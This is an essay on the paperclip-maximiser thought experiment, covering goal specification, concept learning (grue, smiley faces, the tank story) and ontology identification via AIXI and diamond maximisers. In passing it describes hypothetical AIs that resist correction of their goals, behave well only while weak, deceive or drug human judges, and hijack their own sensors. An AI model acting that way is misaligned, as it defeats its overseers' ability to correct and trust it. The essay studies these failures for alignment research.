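# Paperclip maximisers and the gap between an AI's concept of a paperclip and ours

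## The paperclip thought experiment and the two lessons drawn from it

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI safety use it to show that a machine could be extremely capable and still sacrifice everything people care about to a goal they find worthless. In the usual telling, the machine is far more intelligent than any person, nobody manages to switch it off, and it eventually turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclips or paperclip factories.

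A machine that fills space with paperclips must have some rule for telling them from other things, and that rule may differ from the one people use. This is easy to overlook because everyone knows what a paperclip is. The texts that first presented the thought experiment barely touch on it.

### The texts of 2003

On 11 March 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing about how to build a safe superhuman AI, sent a message to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of radical future technology. In a thread titled "who cares if humanity is doomed", he wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected hostile AIs to have any of the qualities under discussion other than "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that such a goal looks stupid to us only because we judge it with the whole of human morality.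 He did not explain how an AI would come to have the goal, or what it would count as a paperclip.

Later that year, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom mentioned paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The first mention is in a list of ways in which a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from earlier technology. Its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist every attempt to change that goal. The second is near the end, in a discussion of risks, where well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake" in designing the machine's goal system, and it converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Nobody asks for paperclips in either passage. The programmers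 presumably meant something else, but Bostrom gives no details of the mistake.

Yudkowsky says the idea was his. The wiki page on the subject at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, at first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and later Yudkowsky's message. The message is the earliest known dated mention, but Bostrom must have written his paper some time before it was published, so the dates don't settle who had the idea first.

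Most people who know the thought experiment know it for a different point, which Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent with almost any goal has reason to gather matter, energy and other resources, because these would help it achieve that goal.

The argument for expecting the machine to resist correction is that an agent judges its options by its current goal. If switching from goal X to goal Y would make X less likely to be achieved, the agent has reason to refuse the switch. Bostrom restricted the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal. He thought it was a reason to give a superintelligence such a goal, since a friendly goal would then last too.

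The argument also applies to the concepts inside a goal. Suppose a machine counts a certain speck of bent metal as a paperclip and its makers do not. Replacing its rule with theirs would lead to fewer paperclips as the machine currently counts them. Once such a machine can defend itself, a mistake about what counts as a paperclip is as hard to correct as a mistake about what to make.

### Asking for paperclips, and getting them by accident

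In the best-known version, somebody does ask for paperclips. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that runs a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In popular retellings, the owner tells the machine to get as many as it can, and it does. The fault lies in the request, which set no upper limit and left out everything else the owner cared about. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that people gave the system the wrong goal.

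The same story can be told with a worthier goal. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki page on a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, has the example of an agent that sets out to eliminate cancer and succeeds by vaporising every human. Paperclips make a clearer illustration because nobody is likely to build such a machine and people have no feelings about the goal either way.

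Yudkowsky rejects the factory version. According to the historical note on LessWrong, he has since said he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which people give the AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The thing that satisfies this goal most fully, per gram of matter, happens to be a molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip. People also dispute whether training would produce such a goal.

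It is unclear from the 2003 texts which account is right. Yudkowsky's message mentions paperclips but not training or molecules. Bostrom describes programmers who make a mistake with a goal system, which sounds like a badly written goal, but the result is paperclips that nobody seems to have wanted, which sounds more like what Yudkowsky described later. The evidence for the original intention is therefore mostly Yudkowsky's own recollection. An earlier revision of the wiki page, preserved on the Alignment Forum, gave inner alignment as "the originally intended lesson" without attribution, while the later revision attributes that claim to Yudkowsky.

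By April 2023 the editors had also renamed the "paperclip maximizer" the "squiggle maximizer" and replaced the paperclips it maximised with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". The new name keeps readers from picturing a factory that makes ordinary paperclips. A squiggle maximiser is an AI that came out of training with an arbitrary goal, one best met by tiny molecular shapes.

Some of those readers objected that the page had replaced one idea with another. They argued that a machine that makes literal paperclips is not an example of a squiggle maximiser, and that sharing an origin does not make the two ideas the same. One of them also asked where anyone had argued that squiggles were a more likely outcome than paperclips or anything else. The first objection seems right, and it is supported by text left over from the earlier version, such as the passage on how the machine would improve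 its own intelligence, where success is still measured in paperclips.

Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, has a sub-entry that uses "paperclip" more loosely, for any configuration of matter people would see as worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". A commenter there explains that people who predict that an AI will become a paperclip maximiser need not expect its goal to be as comprehensible as paperclips. They predict only that it will maximise something that doesn't match human preferences, and that the resulting world will be just as worthless to us as one full of paperclips.

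Neither story addresses what an AI would count as a paperclip. In one, a factory owner asks for paperclips without limit, and the machine is assumed to make real ones that the owner would recognise and could use, but far too many of them. In the other, training gives the machine an arbitrary goal that need not contain a concept of a paperclip at all, and only a human observer would notice that its products resemble paperclips. In a third case, people ask for paperclips and the machine tries to produce whatever it counts as paperclips, which might not hold paper together.

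### Counting paperclips

A *maximiser* is an agent that picks whatever action it expects to yield the most of some quantity, here paperclips. It need not be all-knowing. Yudkowsky's definition in *Paperclip maximizer*, first written in July 2015, requires only that the agent always prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. Yudkowsky's version scores the whole history of the universe at once, and it is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts. In symbols, and leaving out a constant factor,

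$$U = \sum_{x} c(x)\,T(x)$$

where $x$ runs over every object that ever exists, $T(x)$ is the number of seconds for which $x$ lasts as a paperclip, and $c(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is a paperclip and 0 if it is not. A thousand paperclips that last an hour each contribute 3.6 million paperclip-seconds, the same as a single paperclip that lasts about 42 days. Because the function is linear, the agent never has enough: the billionth paperclip adds as much as the first. It will also gamble. Given the choice between a million paperclips for certain and a one per cent chance of a billion, all equally durable, it takes the gamble, since the expected number is ten million.

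Other wordings of the goal differ from Yudkowsky's function more than they seem to. Bostrom wrote of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. A machine with exactly that goal could melt down each finished clip and remake it from the same metal forever. The Alignment Forum's older wiki text described a machine that maximised the number of paperclips "in its collection", which would gain by taking other people's paperclips. Under Yudkowsky's function, melting clips down would be a loss, and stealing them would achieve nothing unless they would last longer in the machine's keeping.

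All of these wordings concern what to do about paperclips once $c$ has picked them out. None of the three authors had reason to specify $c$, because their arguments hold whatever a paperclip is.

The *extension* of the concept is the set of all things it applies to, which are those for which $c(x)$ equals 1. The extension of "paperclip" includes every paperclip that has existed or could exist, even kinds nobody has yet imagined. Small differences in extension do little harm among people. Two colleagues may disagree over whether a novelty item is a paperclip and still order the same box of paperclips. A maximiser, though, looks for the members of the extension that take the fewest resources to make. If strange members at the edge take fewer resources than ordinary ones, it will make almost nothing but the strange ones.

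Three concepts of a paperclip can apply to different sets of objects. The *intended concept* is what the people giving the goal would count as a paperclip, including in cases they have not yet considered. An office manager may never have thought about a paperclip too small to see, but she would probably have a view if she found one under a microscope. The *specified concept* is what the written definition, formula or score counts as a paperclip. If the definition is "a steel wire with three bends", a coat hanger with three bends is a paperclip and a plastic clip is not, whatever its author had in mind. The *learned concept* is the rule a system has acquired from data, such as ten thousand labelled photographs, for sorting paperclips from other things. Nobody wrote that rule, and the people who trained the system may have no way to read it.

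Each of these concepts depends on an *ontology*, the kinds of things and relations an agent uses to represent the world. The office manager's ontology includes wires, sheets of paper, and the relation of one thing holding others together. A machine that represents the world as atoms, or in terms of physics nobody has discovered yet, may have nothing in its ontology that corresponds to a wire until someone works out which arrangements of atoms are wires.

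### Four failures

A request for paperclips can go wrong in at least four ways.

- People write the concept down wrongly. The specified concept departs from the intended one, and the machine follows the definition into a warehouse full of bent coat hangers.
- The machine learns the concept wrongly. Suppose that every clip in the training photographs is shiny and lies on a desk. A rule that looks for small shiny loops on flat surfaces might sort all the photographs just as people would, and then accept a wedding ring on a table and reject a clip that has fallen in the grass.
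- A change of ontology cuts the concept loose. The rule worked as long as the machine represented the world in terms of wires and sheets. Then it adopts a better physics in which neither appears, and the goal has to attach to something in the new picture or to nothing. *Ontology identification* is the problem of making a goal refer to the same things in the world when the agent's ontology is unknown or changes.
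- The machine understands the concept but does not pursue it. It could sort any pile of objects as the office manager would, and predict her verdict on the odd ones, but something else determines what it makes.

All four cases could look the same from outside, because each produces a great many objects that are not paperclips, but they need different remedies. A better definition would prevent the coat hangers, and more varied photographs might correct the mistake with the ring. Neither would help with a machine that knows what its owner means but acts on something else. Researchers can expose a badly learned concept by showing the machine unusual objects and asking which are paperclips, but a machine that understands the concept and ignores it could answer every question correctly.

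Yudkowsky's version, in which training gives the machine an arbitrary goal, is probably the extreme case of an AI that understands what its makers wanted but doesn't pursue it, since a machine able to rebuild matter molecule by molecule could presumably work out what they wanted easily. In the factory story, the goal is written wrongly, but the error is in "as many as possible" rather than in the word "paperclips".

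In 2003 Bostrom suggested a partial remedy. Designers would not always have to spell out a goal in detail, because they could have the superintelligence work out the real intention of a request, which would reduce the danger from "infelicitous wording". This is a strong answer to a badly written definition, since a machine with a good model of people could tell that nobody wanted coat hangers. It might also help with a badly learned concept, if the machine treated the photographs as evidence of what people mean by a paperclip and kept looking for more evidence. But the remedy requires a machine that already aims at the intention behind the request. To build one, designers have to get a concept such as "what they really meant" into its goal, and that concept can be written wrongly, learned wrongly or cut loose too. Bostrom did not think that deferring to the machine let designers relax, and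 he called the choice of its top-level goal a matter "of the utmost importance".

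## What counts as a paperclip: definitions in words and by example

Readers of LessWrong have tried to define "paperclip" in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay "The Design Space of Minds-In-General", which the forum's index page *Mind Space* dates to 25 June 2008. The essay is about how widely possible minds could differ. Paperclips came up some time later, when a commenter wrote that a paperclip maximiser would be very hard to build, even harder than an AI that shared human values.

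This reverses the usual view that paperclips are a goal simple enough for anyone to write down. The commenter, who had worked for a year at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, appealed to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. A machine that knew the laws of physics could supposedly reach human values by a short route. It could find humans either by examining the process that created it or by searching the universe for things that steer the world towards goals. A paperclip depends on everything that produced humans, and also on many accidents of culture.

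Others replied that human values are just as much an accident of evolution. Someone pointed out that people use "paperclipper" for any machine that fills the universe with copies of one thing. The first commenter agreed that such a machine would be easier to build than a friendly one if it didn't matter what it copied, so the disagreement was only about literal paperclips.

The complexity argument seems to fail on its own terms. A machine that can find humans and work out what they value can presumably also work out what they call a paperclip, so the shortest program for paperclips can't be much longer than the one for values. The same commenter made a better point when somebody guessed that a shape to copy would take about a hundred bytes. The commenter asked, "A hundred bytes in what language?" Shape, density and the ability to hold sheets together are not basic properties of the universe,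 and a machine that started from physics alone would need definitions of all of them. If a machine already understood human concepts well enough to follow the description, its makers could describe what humanity wants instead of describing paperclips.

### A recipe, a shape and a cluster

One reader defined a paperclip as a wire 10 cm long and 1 mm in diameter, made of 99.8 per cent iron and 0.2 per cent carbon. Measured from one end, the wire is bent into half-circles from 2 to 2.5 cm, from 2.75 to 3.25 cm and from 5.25 to 5.75 cm, all in the same direction, so that it spirals inwards. The ten numbers in this definition take up twenty bytes at two bytes each, so a hundred bytes is a fair guess for the whole definition if the machine already knows what wires and bends are.

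Following the recipe exactly does not produce a paperclip. Each of the three bent stretches is 5 mm long, so all three half-circles have the same radius, 5/π or about 1.6 mm. If the first 2 cm of wire lies along a line, the first bend carries the wire 3.2 mm to one side and turns it back. The second bend has the same width and turns the same way, so it returns the wire to the original line 2.5 mm short of the point where it left. There the wire would have to pass through itself. A real clip avoids this because its bends have different widths. The recipe's author later reposted it and mentioned that it had received some upvotes. Readers who know what paperclips look like probably correct the mistake without noticing it. A machine that had only the text might conclude that no paperclip can exist, or lift the wire over itself and make a small coil.

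The hundred-byte proposal was looser. It gave the machine a shape to copy and left size and material open.

A third proposal used real paperclips. Sample a million of them from different manufacturers and have a computer find the 10,000 that are most similar to each other. A new object is a paperclip if, on every dimension of comparison, it is closer to one of these than another member of the set is. In symbols, an object $x$ qualifies if the set contains two clips $a$ and $b$ such that

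$$|x_d - a_d| \le |b_d - a_d| \quad \text{for every dimension } d$$

where $x_d$ is the measurement of $x$ on dimension $d$. The original wording asks for strictly closer, which would be a disaster. If all 10,000 clips have exactly three bends, the difference between any two of them on that dimension is zero, nothing can be closer than that, and the rule excludes everything, including the 10,000 clips themselves.

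Another commenter raised three awkward cases. A staple is also a thin piece of shaped metal that people use to hold several sheets together. A one-pound figurine of a paperclip could serve as a paperweight. A computer folder might be a sort of virtual paperclip, perhaps more so if software designers had chosen clips rather than folders as their metaphor. The definitions classify these cases as follows, with a purely functional definition added for comparison.

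| Definition | Staple | One-pound figurine | Computer folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire recipe, with the bends corrected | No | No, over 700 times too heavy | No |
| Shape alone | No | Yes, if the copy is accurate | No |
| Cluster of 10,000 | No, if shape is a dimension | No, if size or weight is a dimension | No, it has no measurements to compare |
| "Holds sheets of paper together" | Yes | Possibly, as a paperweight | Only if files count as paper |

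Most people would probably answer no in all three cases. The recipe and the cluster give the same answer, but only because both are so narrow. The recipe excludes every plastic clip and every clip of another size. The 10,000 most similar clips in a million probably came off the same machine, so the cluster would exclude most of the original million. The person who proposed the cluster acknowledged this and didn't see the false negatives as a loss.

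A more serious weakness is that somebody has to choose the dimensions, and so decide which differences between objects matter. If every dimension comes from a photograph, a good enough picture of a paperclip would count as one. If date of manufacture is a dimension, nothing made next year will count. The proposer was content to let the AI come up with strange dimensions because no human values were needed, but the commenter who raised the awkward cases argued that deciding which differences matter does depend on human values.

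Someone then applied the same procedure to people. It would sample a million people from different continents, find the 10,000 most alike, and count as a person anything that resembles them closely enough, which would exclude most of humanity. The commenter with the awkward cases pointed out that nobody cares if a category fitted to 10,000 manufactured clips excludes some things we would call paperclips, but we care a great deal if one fitted to 10,000 people excludes human beings.

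The difference between a definition that is too narrow and one that is too wide matters even more for a maximiser. If its definition leaves out plastic clips, the machine makes steel ones, and its owner still gets paperclips. But if the definition wrongly includes something much easier to make, the machine makes only that. A designer who only wants paperclips can therefore use a narrow definition. That doesn't work for someone who has to define which beings a machine must protect, because a narrow definition would leave some people unprotected and a wide one would include easily made imitations.

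### The cheapest paperclip

The size of an ordinary clip shows how much material an imitation could save. The wire in the recipe has a volume of π × (0.05 cm)² × 10 cm, or about 0.079 cubic centimetres. At the density of steel, it weighs about 0.62 grams and contains about 6.7 × 10²¹ atoms, so one kilogram of steel makes about 1,600 clips.

If the definition fixes only the shape, a clip with every length divided by a million still counts as a paperclip. Its wire is 100 nanometres long and 1 nanometre thick, about four iron atoms across. Its volume is smaller by a factor of 10¹⁸, which leaves about 6,700 atoms, about sixty of them carbon. A kilogram of steel would make about 1.6 × 10²¹ of these clips.

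Durability would hardly matter here, although Yudkowsky's utility function rewards it. A kilogram of molecular clips that fell apart after one second would score as much as a kilogram of ordinary clips that lasted 32 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe.

Iron wire four atoms thick might not keep its bends, and building with single atoms might take a lot of energy and equipment. But the argument also works with larger clips. Dividing every length of an ordinary clip by a thousand gives wire a thousandth of a millimetre thick. These clips would still be useless in an office, and a kilogram of steel would make a billion times as many of them as of ordinary clips.

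The recipe rules all this out by stating the length and diameter. If it allowed an error of 5 per cent in every dimension, a maximiser would make each clip at the lower limit and save about 14 per cent of the steel, and the owner would hardly notice.

An obvious way to fix the shape definition is to require that a paperclip also hold paper. On its own, this condition is worse than the shape definition, because a staple meets it with roughly a twentieth of the steel and a dab of glue meets it with none. If both conditions apply, the machine has to make something clip-shaped that grips paper, but it can shrink the paper too, down to a few cellulose fibres, unless the definition specifies ordinary office paper, about a tenth of a millimetre thick. Suppose that a clip a tenth of the usual size, made from 1 cm of wire, can just about hold two such sheets. A kilogram of steel then makes 1.6 million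 clips. They would be flimsy and irritating, but they would hold paper, and the machine could make only a thousand times as many of them as ordinary clips, down from 10¹⁸ times as many.

To rule out tiny clips, we could add the condition that people must recognise the object as a paperclip. This condition also does badly on its own, because a photograph might pass, and so might the 6,700-atom speck if the judges saw it through an electron microscope. It works better together with the other conditions. If an object must look right at arm's length and hold two sheets, the version that uses the least material is an ordinary-sized clip of very thin wire, which is close to what a manufacturer cutting costs would sell.

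But the machine's score now depends on human verdicts, which the machine can influence directly. It could deceive the judges, drug them, or breed judges who approve of everything. If one verdict settles the status of a trillion identical objects, corrupting a judge may take far less effort than improving the objects.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the general pattern *perverse instantiation*, which means satisfying the criteria of a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. In his example, a machine whose goal is to make us smile paralyses human facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making us happy, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might well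 know this isn't what anyone meant, but its goal would still be to do what the programmers wrote.

In Bostrom's sequence, each repair leads to a result about as bad as the one before. The paperclip sequence improved while the conditions were about metal and paper, since each condition made the object that took the fewest resources to make more like something an office could use. It became dangerous when a condition referred to people's reactions, and Bostrom's example starts with a condition of that kind. This suggests that a patient designer could define a physical artefact by adding conditions, though two invented sequences are weak evidence for a general rule.

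### Learning from labelled examples

Instead of writing a definition, designers could show a machine examples and let it find the rule, but many rules fit any set of examples.

In a world where objects differ only in being metal or plastic, looped or straight, and visible or microscopic, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible objects. A concept sorts these into paperclips and other things, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Suppose we label the two visible loops as paperclips and the four straight objects as other things. The two microscopic loops have no label, because nobody has ever seen one. Four of the 256 concepts fit all six labels: one includes both microscopic loops, one includes neither, and two include one each.

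With $n$ yes/no attributes there are $2^n$ objects and $2^{2^n}$ concepts, and after labels for $k$ different objects the number of concepts still in play is

$$2^{\,2^n - k}$$

Exactly half of the concepts that fit the labels include any given unlabelled object. In the small world, the microscopic metal loop is a paperclip under two of the four remaining concepts and not under the other two, so the labels give the learner no reason to choose either answer. To classify new objects, the learner must already prefer some concepts to others that fit its examples equally well. Whatever creates this preference is called its *inductive bias*.

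The number of possible concepts grows very quickly as attributes are added. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, in which a program learns which days are good for tennis. Each day has one of three skies and one of two values each for temperature, humidity and wind, which makes 24 possible days and 16,777,216 possible concepts. With forty yes/no attributes there are over a trillion possible objects, and a learner that treated every concept as possible would have to see all of them before it could identify the right concept.

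A practical learner ignores nearly all of these concepts. In the tennis example, it might consider only rules that require particular values for some attributes and leave the rest open, such as "warm, with high humidity". There are 108 of these, plus one that rejects every day. If each new example rules out about half of the remaining rules, seven examples are enough. Even with forty attributes, such a learner needs only about 64 examples. But it can't express a rule like "sunny or warm", so it will never learn that rule if it is the right one. Yudkowsky concluded that learning "is nearly all inductive bias", because a learner rules out far more concepts before seeing any data than it does afterwards.

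The same restriction helps in the world of eight objects, but it still leaves two rules that fit the six labels: "looped" and "looped and visible". A learner biased toward shorter rules selects "looped" and so counts the molecular clip as a paperclip. A bias toward simple rules is among the most defensible a learner can have, but here it gives an answer people would reject.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same puzzle half a century earlier. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to conflicting predictions about the first emerald someone digs up after the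 date.

Whether green or grue is the simpler rule depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Grue seems artificial to us because its definition includes a date. Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would find our words artificial, since they would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Goodman thought people rely on green because the word has a long record of successful use in predictions. This explains the habit but doesn't show that a different kind of mind would share it. W. V. Quine raised a related doubt about whether a translator can ever know what a foreign word refers to.

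Grue is a weaker warning about AI than the molecular paperclip in one way. Nobody expects a learner to settle on grue by accident, because it takes effort even to state. But a learner with an ordinary vocabulary could arrive at "looped", which is shorter than the rule people want.

### Smiley faces the size of molecules

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give an AI good values by example in his 2001 article "Super-Intelligent Machines". People would first build relatively simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

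Hibbard replied indignantly, in 2006 according to Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He said that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser of human expressions that is more accurate than any human. This recogniser "will certainly not be fooled", he wrote, by molecular pictures of smiley faces. He said Yudkowsky should not assume a machine too poor to make distinctions that are trivial to people.

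Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008). Suppose the training data contain three smiles labelled positive and eight other things, a mix of frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. The machine later encounters new things, including another smile, some galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. One rule picks out only the new smile, and another also picks out the molecular faces. Both rules fit all eleven labels, so the data give no reason to prefer the first. Yudkowsky argued that a molecular face is easy to tell from a human one because the two are physically different, but that whether to call both of them smiles depends on what the person asking wants. Someone sorting artworks, for example, might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint.

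Yudkowsky accused Hibbard of two mistakes. The first was to underestimate how complicated the concept is, because people use their values to settle odd cases without noticing. Some of those values have not yet affected any judgement. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of people from ancient Greece, labelled as living or dead, could not teach a machine how to judge her case, because nobody then was on life support and the considerations that divided her family had no effect on the labels. The second mistake was to assume that a conclusion Hibbard would find stupid must also seem stupid to a machine.

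*Magical Categories* also includes a well-known story about a machine that learned the wrong concept. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It classified the other half perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers' check could not have caught this, because the photographs they held back came from the same days as the training photographs.

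Yudkowsky had come across several versions of the story but never found an original source, and he wrote that it "might or might not be fact". The story illustrates the problem well but is no evidence that the problem occurs. Later experiments on systems that did learn the wrong concept are much better evidence. Yudkowsky concluded that success on the training examples doesn't guarantee success in a different context. He thought the problem could be solved, but not with patches.

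Yudkowsky's essay also argues that a machine could have the right concept of a smile and still have the wrong goal. Even if Hibbard's machine learned exactly which expressions count as smiles, it would behave well only while it was weak and had to please people to get them. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire human faces into permanent smiles and mass-produce them. In 2004 Hibbard had revised his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would help to define happiness. Yudkowsky thought this would only change what the machine mass-produced, to whatever it grouped with programmers saying "yes, that's happiness".

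### The case for Hibbard

Yudkowsky's molecular face is a weaker objection to Hibbard's actual proposal than to a caricature of it that covers only faces. The proposal also covered voices and body language, and a molecule has neither. Anything that met the whole proposal would have to move and make sounds, just as a paperclip that must hold paper can't be made of only 6,700 atoms. One reader of *Magical Categories* accepted the general point but found the smiley faces wildly implausible, and suggested that an AI that drugged the water supply to make everyone content would be a better example.

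A deeper reply on Hibbard's behalf is that the counting argument proves too much, because it applies to every concept, including "bridge" and "electron". A learner that took all possible concepts equally seriously would never learn anything, so it could not design a factory. Any machine capable enough to be dangerous must therefore have an inductive bias that suits the world, and human beings have a bias that suits the same world. A capable learner might share much of ours, in which case it would draw the line around smiles or paperclips roughly where we do, even in cases that none of its examples covered.

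Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued along these lines in the comments. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal because it was too shallow to reflect the intention behind it. But he thought the key to intelligence was the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused smiling faces with happy people. Another commenter added that a machine stupid enough to make this mistake would fail in many other ways first.

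For paperclips, the reply is quite persuasive. A learner that understood materials well would know that a clip of 6,700 atoms can't grip a sheet of paper, and that people keep paperclips to grip paper. Putting the speck in a different category would help it predict what offices buy and how people use it. If the learner's attributes include "can hold a sheet of paper", a rule that excludes the speck may be just as short as "looped".

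Hibbard's reply is weaker for smiles because it treats the ability to tell two things apart as the same as choosing which one a goal refers to. Legg's machine has separate concepts of a smiling face and a happy person. If every smiling face in its training data belonged to a happy person, the labels would fit both concepts, and a machine with excellent abstractions could still attach its goal to the wrong one without being mistaken about the world.

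Timing is also a problem. In the 2001 proposal, relatively simple machines do the learning and people hard-wire the result into cleverer ones, but Hibbard's later reply relies on a recogniser that surpasses humans. One of Legg's opponents in the comments worried about this gap because an early AI might be clever enough to design its successors but still too dumb to understand human values. By the time a successor understood them, the goal would already be in place.

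Loosemore went further than Hibbard and dismissed a whole family of such scenarios. He argued that the machines in them are so fundamentally incoherent as to be extremely implausible, and that a real one would probably detect the incoherence in its design and modify itself to remove it. This may be right for a machine whose builders made it look for such conflicts. But a machine can count molecular faces as smiles and know that people don't without contradiction, because it can follow a different rule from ours while having an accurate belief about ours.

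Counting possible concepts doesn't tell us how often this would happen. In the world of eight objects, four concepts fit the six labels and only one was the concept people wanted, but a learner could pick that one every time or never, depending on its inductive bias, so the chance of success isn't necessarily one in four. The staple, the molecular clip, grue and the smiley faces show that a machine could agree with people about every example it had seen and disagree about the next one. They don't show how likely that is, because the probability depends on the inductive biases of the learners people actually build.

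## What happens to a goal when the AI's picture of the world changes

A perfect definition of a paperclip would be useless to an AI that couldn't identify paperclips in its own picture of the world. To study this problem without arguing over what counts as a paperclip, theorists replaced the paperclip with diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. A *diamond maximiser* is an agent that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Writing a program for one is an open problem, even if it could run on a computer with unlimited power.

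The definition of diamond doesn't mention size, use or anybody's opinion, so the machine would gain nothing by shrinking the product or drugging the judges. It does cover at least one strange case, a gas called neopentane. Each neopentane molecule has five carbon atoms, with the central one bonded to the other four, so one atom per molecule counts as "diamond". That is only a fifth of the gas's carbon, whereas nearly all the carbon in a large diamond crystal counts. A machine trying to get the most "diamond" from its carbon would therefore make real diamond.

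The goal could still fail for two reasons. The programmers might not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since there may be something undiscovered beneath protons and quarks. Or they might know what diamonds are but not where the agent's internal model represents them.

### AIXI

The usual example of an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs, and it considers every program that takes AIXI's actions as input and prints predicted observations and rewards. It discards the programs that have made wrong predictions and gives each remaining program $q$ a weight of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore counts for 1,024 times as much. AIXI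 then picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_q 2^{-|q|}\,R(q,a)$$

where $R(q,a)$ is the total reward that $q$ predicts if AIXI takes action $a$ and continues as well as it can. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can finish this calculation. A finite variant called AIXI-tl considers only programs below a certain length that run within a certain time.

To make AIXI maximise diamond, programmers would have to replace $R(q,a)$ with the amount of diamond that would exist if $q$ were true. Predicted rewards are easy to read because every program prints them in the same format, but no program has to print an amount of diamond. One program might keep a table of what is at each point in space, another might keep a list of objects, and a third might use compressed code that no human could follow. The same string of bits could represent a carbon atom in one program and a shade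 of grey in another. Arbital gives the extreme example of a program that simulates a whole universe, waits for a superintelligent civilisation to evolve there, and gets that civilisation to predict AIXI's next observation. To count diamonds with this program, the programmers' formula would have to find the civilisation and then find the concept of a diamond in its thoughts.

The programmers can refer to AIXI's observations, so they could reward it for seeing pictures of diamonds. It would then take control of its own webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds.

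### A world of indivisible atoms

Suppose the programmers know the physics of about 1900, which includes atoms but not nuclei. They restrict the agent's hypotheses to simulated universes made of indivisible atoms, all stored in the same format. Every carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The agent can measure how much diamond a universe contains by counting the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Suppose also that the agent knows how the atoms in each simulated universe would affect its webcam.

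Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic. For each possible action, it counts the diamond that would result in each simulated universe that fits its observations, then averages the counts, weighted by each universe's probability. In a universe of indivisible atoms, it would be a real diamond maximiser.

In our universe, AIXI-atomic would eventually see the results of experiments on nuclei and quantum effects. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and carry on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't draw this conclusion because all its hypotheses are about indivisible atoms. It could still explain the results, because indivisible atoms could form a computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer of this kind is simulating the experiments and controlling what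 the webcam shows.

AIXI-atomic then tries to maximise the diamond in the universe outside that computer. Its actions are hard to predict, but it would make what we call diamond only if doing so somehow affected the outer universe.

Letting the agent imagine quantum universes wouldn't help by itself. Suppose its utility function gives zero to any universe in which it finds no type-6 objects, and the agent is almost certain, with probability $p$, that it lives in such a universe. The expected utility of action $a$ is

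$$p \times 0 + (1-p)\,D(a)$$

where $D(a)$ is the amount of diamond to expect in the universes that do contain indivisible carbon. The factor $1-p$ is the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions by $D(a)$ alone, even if $p$ is 99.9999 per cent. It would give up a planet of ordinary diamond for a tiny chance of one more atom of the indivisible kind.

We know about quantum mechanics now, but physicists have believed in quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. A more immediate danger is that the agent will reorganise its model to save computing power. The type-6 objects might disappear because the agent has found a more compact way to represent the same molecules. According to Arbital, this kind of change should come long before an agent discovers any new physics.

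### Which atoms are carbon

Attaching an old goal to a new picture of the world is called the *utility rebinding problem*. Replacing "type 6" with "six protons" may not be enough, because the new picture may contain distinctions that the old one lacked.

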